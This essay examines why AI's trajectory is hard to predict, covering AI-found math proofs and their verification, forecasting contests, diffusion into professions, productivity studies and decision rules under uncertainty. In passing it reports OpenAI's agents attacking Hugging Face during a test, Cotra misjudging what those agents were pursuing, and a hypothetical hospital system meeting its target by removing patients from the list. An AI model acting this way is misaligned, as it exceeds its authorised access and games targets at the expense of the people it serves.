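A model that has read very widely can find things specialists have missed. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published work he hadn't seen, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom could not have guessed which papers it would find, but he could easily check them. Wide reading by itself makes a system's conclusions surprising, but not hard to verify.

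Synthesis, or combining findings from different places, is harder to follow. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, points out that each new piece of information has to fit with every other piece. With *n* pieces there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 pieces make 190 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500. Someone who had read all 1,000 pieces would have thought about very few of those pairs.

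One of OpenAI's recent proofs seems to be largely a synthesis. It concerns the Riemann Hypothesis of 1859, which says that the important zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscript presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Specialists already had much of the material but hadn't combined it in this way.

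Many copies of a system can also pool what they find, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they set up a shared message board. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade continue for another, then for every AI instance developers can run today, they could run more instances than there are people on Earth. Pooling spreads errors as well as findings. Another of OpenAI's new proofs, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other results that the company published with it. If each of the three arguments independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, there is an 86 per cent chance that all of them are.

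### Vinge's argument

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people cannot foresee a world shaped by minds greater than their own. Later writers on AI turned this into an argument about particular choices, usually with chess as the example. A weak player who could predict every move a champion would make could play those moves and do as well as the champion. The weak player doesn't play that well, so they cannot predict every move.

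The argument holds for chess, but it rules out less than people often think. The weak player may be able to predict most of the moves, since many are forced or obvious. Someone who guesses each move correctly 90 per cent of the time has about a 1.5 per cent chance of getting all 40 moves in a game right, and one wrong guess may be enough to lose. The argument also applies only where predicting a choice is enough to copy it. A tennis coach, for example, may know exactly where a champion will serve but be unable to hit that serve.

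Although the champion's moves are unpredictable, the result of the game is not. Chess ratings give a player who is rated *D* points above an opponent an expected score of

*E* = 1 / [1 + 10^(−*D*/400)]

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With a lead of 800 points, *E* is 0.99. A spectator who doesn't understand a single move can therefore be almost certain who will win.

Forecasting a win in this way requires a measure of strength, and research mathematics had nothing like a chess rating. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes, but the date of the proof surprised people. A week earlier forecasters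 had still expected a proof in 2035, according to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is a Millennium Prize Problem, so the proof also confirms the forecast of those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel who thought AI would probably help to solve one by 2040.

Alpöge's account of the work fits Vinge's argument well. He had steered Claude towards combining two quite different ideas, and Claude then proposed steps that left him "in awe". He added of the most startling one, "And yet, what else could it be?" He could recognise that the step was good, though he had not been able to predict it.

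The spectator at a chess match also knows what the champion wants and doesn't care how the champion gets it. People using an AI system may not know what it is trying to achieve, and they may care how it does so. Ajeya Cotra was badly wrong about what OpenAI's agents were trying to achieve in July, even though she knew the tasks they had received. If a hospital tells a system to shorten its waiting list, the system might find ways to treat more patients or to remove patients from the list. Either would meet the target, so a correct forecast that the system will meet it would not help the hospital decide whether to use the system.

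### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI gave mathematicians 722 manuscripts to check, all produced by a model it had not released. They covered 372 open problems, so OpenAI was claiming progress on roughly 9 per cent of the 4,000 or so problems the model had tried. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company also said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

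Readers have much more reason to trust a result if OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

| | With a complete Lean proof | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of main results | About 42% | About 58% |
| Who or what has checked the reasoning | A computer, step by step | Human readers and AI reviewers, to varying degrees |
| What could still be wrong | The formal statement may differ from the claim in the paper | Any step may be wrong |
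| Manuscripts withdrawn | None | 3 |

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some for faulty proofs and others for problems with statements or citations.

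The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only errors that somebody found and could not repair, so they don't give an error rate, and closer checking may find many more errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an automated checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's own reviewers had missed these mistakes and outside experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived correction. This evidence comes from a paper that describes the checker, and eleven prominent preprints are not a random sample, but it suggests that mistakes are common in these papers and that fatal ones are much rarer. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland similarly thinks most of the results in the October release will prove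 correct or fixable, but he worries about the majority that have no Lean proof.

Some of the papers are also very hard to read. A mathematician looked up one of his favourite problems and found the manuscript so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away, according to a colleague writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that when a computer checks a Lean proof, it confirms that the proof establishes the proposition written in Lean, given the definitions and axioms it uses. A person still has to check that this is the proposition people care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a programmer wrongly defined every odd number as prime, the computer would accept a one-line proof of the conjecture, because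 every even number is 1 plus an odd number.

Such mismatches happen. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September with a Lean proof attached. Four weeks later, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but not the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

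The quasi-Riemann result has much better support. Its manuscript is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to differ from the intended claim. Other people have repeated the computer check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have also worked through the argument.

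### Checking and finding

The main objection to the argument from volume is that checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. If people can test a system's conclusion, they don't have to survey everything it considered. For example, a computer might need years to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but anyone with a computer can confirm the answer instantly by multiplying them.

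One example is the proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, which consists of 17 million lines of Lean. At three seconds a line, a person would need nearly five years of eight-hour days to read it once. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof in about a day. They used several independent checking programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

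So the premise about checking is false where people can state a question formally and a machine can verify the answer. The premise about anticipation is better supported. Alpöge admits that he published a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Other mathematicians know from the certification that the theorem is true, but they will need to understand the proof before they can judge what else its methods might solve.

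Checking is also much harder without a formal proof. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve Navier–Stokes and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, but the company has yet to formalise and verify most of its October results. Reviews by other AI systems help only somewhat. In one case described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, three AI reviews found nothing wrong with a repaired proof, and OSVerify then found an error that broke it. Checking a pension reform would be harder still for a finance ministry, because nobody can state in a formal language such as Lean that the reform will work.

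### AI systems as forecasters

The ability to combine information may reduce uncertainty in forecasting, where predictions can be scored once events have happened. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing contest called ForecastBench, in which language models and people estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers in training. The institute uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025, after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Based on the trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025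 to January 2028. An AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in Metaculus's summer 2025 tournament, in which most of the competitors were human.

These results count against a simple version of the argument from volume. A model can read thousands of reports overnight, and a minister who can't review them may still learn from the model's track record that its probability estimates are reliable. Combining so much information makes a system's conclusions hard to anticipate, but it could also make elections or commodity prices somewhat easier to predict.

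But forecasting contests can score only questions that resolve soon. A model's record in them is as weak a guide as a person's to accuracy on long-range questions, such as what the labour market will look like in 2045.

Pilditch, a psychologist, thinks organisations will rely on AI for such long-range questions anyway. He argues that when a problem is hard, people want help with it but also struggle to spot the AI's mistakes. If nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, people trust plausible answers more than they should. Managers then check the system less and use it more, and other organisations take its wide use as a sign that it works. He calls this the "reasoning under uncertainty trap".

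A government that relies on a model for major decisions may get too little feedback to judge whether the model's forecasts are accurate. Suppose it makes five such decisions in a generation, and the model gives each an 80 per cent chance of success. About four should succeed if the model is right about the odds, and about three if the true chance is only 60 per cent. The government would learn almost nothing about the model from a difference of one failure, whereas a weather service that makes hundreds of forecasts a year would soon notice the same fault.

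Pilditch's case rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measured harm. He complained in 2024 that there was no positive evidence of models outperforming people at such reasoning, a claim that needs updating as forecasting contests produce results. He thinks better-than-human performance is "eminently feasible", but he asks for accurate knowledge of how well a system performs on each kind of problem. An agency could get some of this by having its model make many short-range forecasts on the subject it advises about, and publishing the scores. Poor scores would be a good reason to distrust the model's long-range advice, though the agency would still be unsure of the limits of a model that scored well.

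## The spread of AI into new professions

Even if an agency knew exactly how accurate its model's forecasts were, it couldn't tell how many other agencies would use such a model, or for what. That depends on diffusion, the spread of a capability from first demonstration into regular use across firms and occupations. Like steam power and electricity, AI is what economists call a general-purpose technology: many industries can use it, it keeps improving, and its users have to make changes of their own to benefit from it.

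AI's entry into new professions is the last of the four common reasons to think its trajectory is deeply uncertain, because what people learn about AI in one profession may not apply much to the next.

### What a capability forecast leaves out

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that next year's models will review a commercial lease as accurately as a junior lawyer. A law firm might use the models to review leases and move its juniors to other work. If reviews become cheaper, shopkeepers who never paid anyone to read a lease might start coming to the firm, which would then hire more people. Or tenants might use the models themselves and stop going to lawyers. Demand for junior lawyers could therefore stay level, rise or fall even if the forecast is correct.

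People also use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, it asked how much more value they created with AI, because this can differ from how much faster they worked. With AI, a researcher might spend one hour building an interactive display that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The work is 20 times faster, but the display may be worth little if nobody would have spent 20 hours on it.

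Courts, licensing bodies and professions then respond to the new uses. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Some other judges began requiring lawyers to say whether they had used AI, a rule nobody could have predicted from a scaling law.

AI's abilities may carry over between professions fairly smoothly. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT (2026) had workers evaluate AI performance more than 17,000 times on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own jobs. The researchers found substantial evidence of steady improvement across most tasks and little sign of abrupt surges confined to a few. The results are preliminary and leave out physical work, but they suggest that the uncertainty about new professions comes more from how people will use AI than from what it will be able to do.

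### The lag between ability and use

The lag between a capability's arrival and its wide use can matter a lot. For example, suppose a capability will arrive in 2 to 8 years, and wide use will follow 3 to 25 years later.

| | Earliest | Latest | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability arrives | 2 years | 8 years | 6 years |
| Lag before wide use | 3 years | 25 years | 22 years |
| Wide use | 5 years | 33 years | 28 years |

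The lag accounts for 22 of the 28 years of spread, so even a perfect forecast of when the capability will arrive would leave most of the uncertainty. If every value within each range is equally likely, and the lag doesn't depend on the arrival date, the arrival date accounts for only 6² / (6² + 22²), or about 7 per cent, of the variance in the total.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the longest lag is the most open to dispute. If very capable systems could cut that lag from 25 years to 8, wide use would be 5 to 16 years away. A planner's range therefore depends heavily on whether AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies did.

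### Normal technology and its critics

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. The essay distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the distinction with law. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. According to the review, Narayanan and Kapoor class most advances in generative AI so far as invention. In slides on the essay, Narayanan adds that testing a model does not show whether products built on it are useful.

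People who expect slow diffusion point to regulatory approval, liability, the work of reorganising firms, and resistance from workers and the public. Those who expect fast diffusion reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They also argue, as Sarma and colleagues report, that very capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems of their own deployment. Electricity could not help factories to adopt it in this way. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, argues that even if effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies.

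This is a good reason not to treat electricity's timetable as a forecast, but it is not evidence that AI will remove the barriers. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat AGI as a solvent for human institutions. A better system can plausibly overcome technical barriers, for instance by learning a hospital's outdated record software or training the staff. But it cannot license itself to practise medicine, however good its diagnoses are. Patients can still get around that barrier by asking a model at home, so AI may spread quickly among a profession's clients but slowly within the profession.

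### Trials of productivity

AI's effects are best documented in software development. Programmers adopted language models early and don't need a licence to write code, so AI should have spread there about as fast as it can in any profession.

An earlier experiment with management consultants showed that the effect of AI depends on the task. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group work to do with GPT-4. The model helped them do more and better work on tasks within its range, but made their work substantially worse on tasks outside it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this uneven boundary the "jagged technological frontier". Extrapolating from one task to another is risky because two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant may lie on opposite sides of the frontier.

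Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large software projects on which they had worked for about five years. For each task a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. The researchers measured the change in average time:

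*S* = (time with AI allowed / time with AI forbidden) − 1

*S* was 0.19, so a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, which would have meant 48 minutes. Outside experts had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent.

The slowdown is weak evidence about other settings, because these developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used the main AI tool before. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured matters more for forecasting, because much of the evidence on how AI affects professionals' work comes from asking them.

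METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to reduce the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had withheld some tasks from the study to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

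Withholding tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of all tasks, does nothing for the others, and all tasks are equally long. The true saving is about 17 per cent. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be 10 per cent, and if they withhold all of them, it will be zero.

So a change in professional norms damaged the experiment meant to measure AI's effect. The same could happen in other professions. By the time AI is important enough to study in medicine or law, doctors and lawyers may consider it unreasonable to work without it, and researchers will struggle to find a comparison group.

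### From code to finished software

AI can speed up a task without increasing a profession's output by as much. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Developers first had tools that completed lines of code, then agents that worked alongside them, and finally agents that worked alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

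| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. If *X* is AI's output, *H* is human effort, both start at 1, and both count equally (an assumption made here for simplicity), a stage produces

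*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling *X* raises *Y* by 21 per cent, but multiplying *X* by a million raises it by only 26 per cent, because people cannot review any faster. If AI took over the reviewing too, so that *H* grew along with *X*, this limit would disappear and output would grow in proportion. The effect of AI on a profession could therefore look small for years and then grow quickly, even if AI's ability improved at a steady rate. The effect would also depend on when firms trusted AI to check AI, which is a matter of norms and liability as much as ability.

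The extra software doesn't seem to have found many users so far. New apps have multiplied in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data fit both explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves. Narayanan's slides mention people creating simple apps with AI and, later, "extreme personalization". If many people write small programs for their own use, download counts will miss this new use of AI.

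The study is observational, so developers who adopted AI may have become more productive anyway. Demirer and colleagues tested for this in several ways, including a check that adopters and the developers they were matched with had similar productivity trends before adoption. They caution that software is by far the most advanced application of generative AI and that their estimates may not hold in other fields.

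### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a useful general-purpose technology may show little benefit at first because firms have to retrain staff and redesign their work to gain from it, and national statistics mostly don't count the results of those changes as output.

Suppose 100 people in a firm write 100 reports a week, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning the work around AI. Output drops to 90 reports, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the ten are creating something valuable. A year later the redesign is finished, and the 100 people write 120 reports a week. A chart of productivity would dip and then rise well above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

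Electricity followed a similar course. Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Sarma and colleagues cite the economic historian Paul David's finding that measurable gains in productivity took decades. In a passage quoted by Fortune, the economist Daron Acemoglu writes that gains from AI also require changes in organisation, complementary investment and training.

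The J-curve is plausible, but it makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. During the dip, a firm whose redesign will succeed looks like a firm that is wasting its money. Sarma and colleagues report that research in Denmark found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. This finding fits both the start of a J-curve and a technology with modest benefits. Anyone who invokes the J-curve should therefore say by when they expect productivity to rise.

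### How many firms use AI

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI vary widely, largely because surveys differ in which firms they cover and what they ask. The US Census Bureau surveys a broad sample of businesses every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the results. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, counts businesses that pay for AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had attended the bank's programme for small businesses.

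| Who was surveyed | What counts as use | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US businesses with employees, autumn 2026 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses, September 2026 | Paying for an AI product or service | More than half | FRED Blog |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use of AI | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
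| 2,473 alumni of the Goldman Sachs programme, August 2026 | Any use of AI | 86% | The Tribune |

The Census figure is probably the best guide to American businesses in general, most of which are very small. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share was 40.7 per cent among businesses with at least 250 employees. Before November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and the share never exceeded about 13 per cent for firms of any size. It then broadened the question, so if a chart joined the two series, much of the jump would come from the new wording.

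On the new question, the overall share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. It would reach half in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line, or in a little over two if it followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. This part of AI's spread looks fairly predictable. Use in health care and social assistance grew faster, from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent, even though the sector has some of the strictest rules. But the question covers any business function, so much of that growth may be in billing and paperwork instead of diagnosis.

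Even where many people use AI, they can also use it very little. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey regularly used AI, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut jobs by 0.7 per cent, while employees expected it to add jobs. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 15 per cent of the businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations, and 84 per cent of those using it reported no change in their workforce.

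So far, AI has spread quickly across professions, but its use within each has deepened slowly, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But nearly all of this evidence concerns systems that still need human supervision, so it can't show what would happen with systems that don't need it.

### The dispute over young workers

AI may be affecting young workers first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of Americans and finds no widespread loss of jobs. It does find that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10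 ≈ 0.81). More than 40 per cent of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people without dismissing more of them.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, which accompanies the revised paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give reasons for and against attributing the gap to AI. The gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, it remains when they exclude technology firms, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks instead of to assist workers. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use, and national surveys show a smaller gap. They conclude that they can't determine from their data how much of the gap AI caused.

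European studies also disagree, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14 per cent since late 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations grew. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the 27 member states. Between 2022 and 2025, the hiring rate it measured fell from 17.9 to 15.9 per cent for young workers and from 10.2 to 8.9 per cent for those aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger relative drop.

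The studies differ enough in method that both could be right. Eurofound counted everyone aged 15 to 29 and classified occupations by how much people use AI in them, while ifo counted a narrower age group and classified occupations by how much AI could be used in them. An effect on 22-year-olds in a few office jobs could disappear in an average that includes teenagers, waiters and nurses. Germany also has fewer people in their early twenties than it used to, and ifo lists demographic change and longer education among the other possible causes.

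If AI did cause the American pattern, the effects may include some that current figures cannot show. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people have lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on knowledge from practice. But experienced workers acquired that knowledge as juniors. Each firm that saves money by giving juniors' work to AI reduces the number of people who will be able to review AI's work in 2040. By then, AI may be able to review its own work, or professions may have found other ways to train people, but we cannot predict which from payroll data or the history of electricity.

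### What slow diffusion would change

Slow diffusion would make the near future easier to predict. If several years usually pass between the demonstration of an AI ability and its wide use, a labour ministry preparing next year's budget can largely ignore abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Late adopters could also learn from early ones. A small hospital that waits three years before buying an AI system can see how larger hospitals fared with it, although the system it buys may by then be different.

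It would do much less to reveal the eventual effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim otherwise. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls unpredictable social effects a hallmark of powerful technologies, because they come from complex interactions between technology and people. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions and some harms of chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people had predicted did not happen. They are also uncertain about the next three to five years, even about how abilities that AI already has will spread. Their view is compatible with deep uncertainty about where AI will lead, and it differs from the fast view mainly in how long people will have to notice and respond.

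How useful that time is depends on whether a decision can wait. The hospital can postpone its purchase, but a medical school has to decide now what to teach students who will enrol in 2026 and finish their specialist training in about 2038. If a capability that could transform their specialty is 5 to 33 years from wide use, that use may come anywhere from seven years before they qualify to 21 years after.

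## Rules for choosing when probabilities are not agreed

A medical school that must set its curriculum now can't wait for forecasters to agree, and governments often can't either. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing anyway. The rules differ mainly in how much a decision-maker must know about the odds, from an exact probability for every possible future to nothing.

### One decision and three futures

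Suppose a government is considering letting AI agents handle benefit claims. It can proceed nationwide at once, deploy the agents in stages starting with a few offices, or halt the plan. The future may be benign (the agents work well), mixed (they work but make costly mistakes) or severe (they do harm that takes years to repair). The table gives the value of each option in each future, in arbitrary units.

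| Option | Benign | Mixed | Severe | Worst result | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 100 | 20 | −200 | −200 | 200 |
| Deploy in stages | 60 | 40 | −40 | −40 | 40 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

These numbers are pure invention, and changing them can change the verdicts. They only help to show why the rules disagree.

### Expected value

The expected value of an option is its average result, with each future weighted by its probability. Suppose the mixed future has a probability of 0.3 and the severe one a probability of *q*, which leaves 0.7 − *q* for the benign one. The expected values are then:

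- proceed: 100(0.7 − *q*) + 20(0.3) − 200*q* = 76 − 300*q*
- deploy in stages: 60(0.7 − *q*) + 40(0.3) − 40*q* = 54 − 100*q*
- halt: 0

Proceeding comes out best if *q* is below 0.11, deploying in stages if *q* is between 0.11 and 0.54, and halting if *q* is above 0.54.

Experts on AI can easily disagree enough that their estimates fall on both sides of such a threshold, as AI Impacts' respondents did about the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. A failed benefits system is a much smaller disaster, but if advisers were as divided about *q*, the option with the highest expected value would depend on whose estimate the government used.

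Expected value also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 1. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that reasonable people can give extra weight to bad results even when they know the odds. On her rule, the calculation starts from an option's worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the answer is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*². With *q* at 0.05, that person gets:

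- proceed: −200 + 0.95² × 220 + 0.65² × 80 ≈ 32
- deploy in stages: −40 + 0.95² × 80 + 0.65² × 20 ≈ 41

The ordinary expected values at the same *q* are 61 and 49, so caution about risk reverses the choice. It lowers the threshold for proceeding from 0.11 to about 0.026. Buchak notes that such differences in attitude matter most for one-time, high-stakes choices, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over a long series of small gambles.

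*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to concentrate on bad outcomes. One is dislike of risk, which can apply even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. The other is ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds that people show when betting on Ellsberg's urn.

### Maximin and minimax regret

The maximin rule chooses the option with the best worst result and needs no probabilities. In the example it picks halting, whose worst result is 0.

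Maximin is hard to defend as a general rule, because it would still recommend halting the plan if the severe future had a one-in-a-million chance and the benign one were worth a million units. The recommendation to halt also relies heavily on the assumption that halting is safe. If the old benefits system were close to collapse, and keeping it meant a loss of 60 in the severe future, maximin would favor staged deployment instead.

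An option's regret in a given future is the gap between its value and that of the best option in that future. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the government deploys in stages, its regret is 40 in the benign future, zero in the mixed one and 40 in the severe one. The largest regret is 200 for proceeding and 100 for halting, so the rule favors deploying in stages.

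The rule seems sensible here, but adding an option can change how it ranks the others. Suppose a minister adds a fourth option, a crash programme worth 300 in the benign future, −100 in the mixed one and −600 in the severe one. The largest regrets become 600 for the crash programme, 300 for halting, 240 for stages and 200 for proceeding. The rule now selects proceeding, although the new option ranks last and the original three are unchanged. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding an extravagant proposal to the list.

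The case for staged deployment also depends on the trial containing the damage. If staged deployment lost 150 in the severe future instead of 40, its largest regret would be 150 and the rule would favor halting. Trials of some AI systems may fail to contain the damage, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Advisers who can't agree on a single probability may still agree on a range, which decision theorists call an imprecise probability. Suppose they agree that *q* lies between 0.02 and 0.30.

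| Option | Expected value if *q* = 0.02 | If *q* = 0.11 | If *q* = 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 70 | 43 | −14 |
| Deploy in stages | 52 | 43 | 24 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Proceeding ranks above staging at some values of *q* in the range and below it at others, but staging ranks above halting at every value. The government can therefore rule out halting without settling the dispute over *q*. Some theorists would apply no further rule and let it choose either of the other two options.

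A stricter rule applies maximin to the expected values, choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. That option is stages, at 24. A compromise rule gives weight *w* to each option's lowest expected value and 1 − *w* to its highest. Proceeding scores 70 − 84*w* and stages scores 52 − 28*w*, so stages wins if *w* is above about 0.32, which doesn't require extreme pessimism.

The main difficulty is choosing the ends of the range. If the upper end were 0.60, the worst-case expectation for stages would be −6 and the strict rule would pick halting. People who can't agree on a probability may not agree on its limits either, and the most worried adviser can determine the choice by insisting on a higher upper limit.

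### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before an option fails to meet a stated requirement. An option's robustness is the largest error *h* for which it still meets the requirement at every value within *h* of the estimate. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* traces the theory to Ben-Haim's work on the reliability of mechanical structures.

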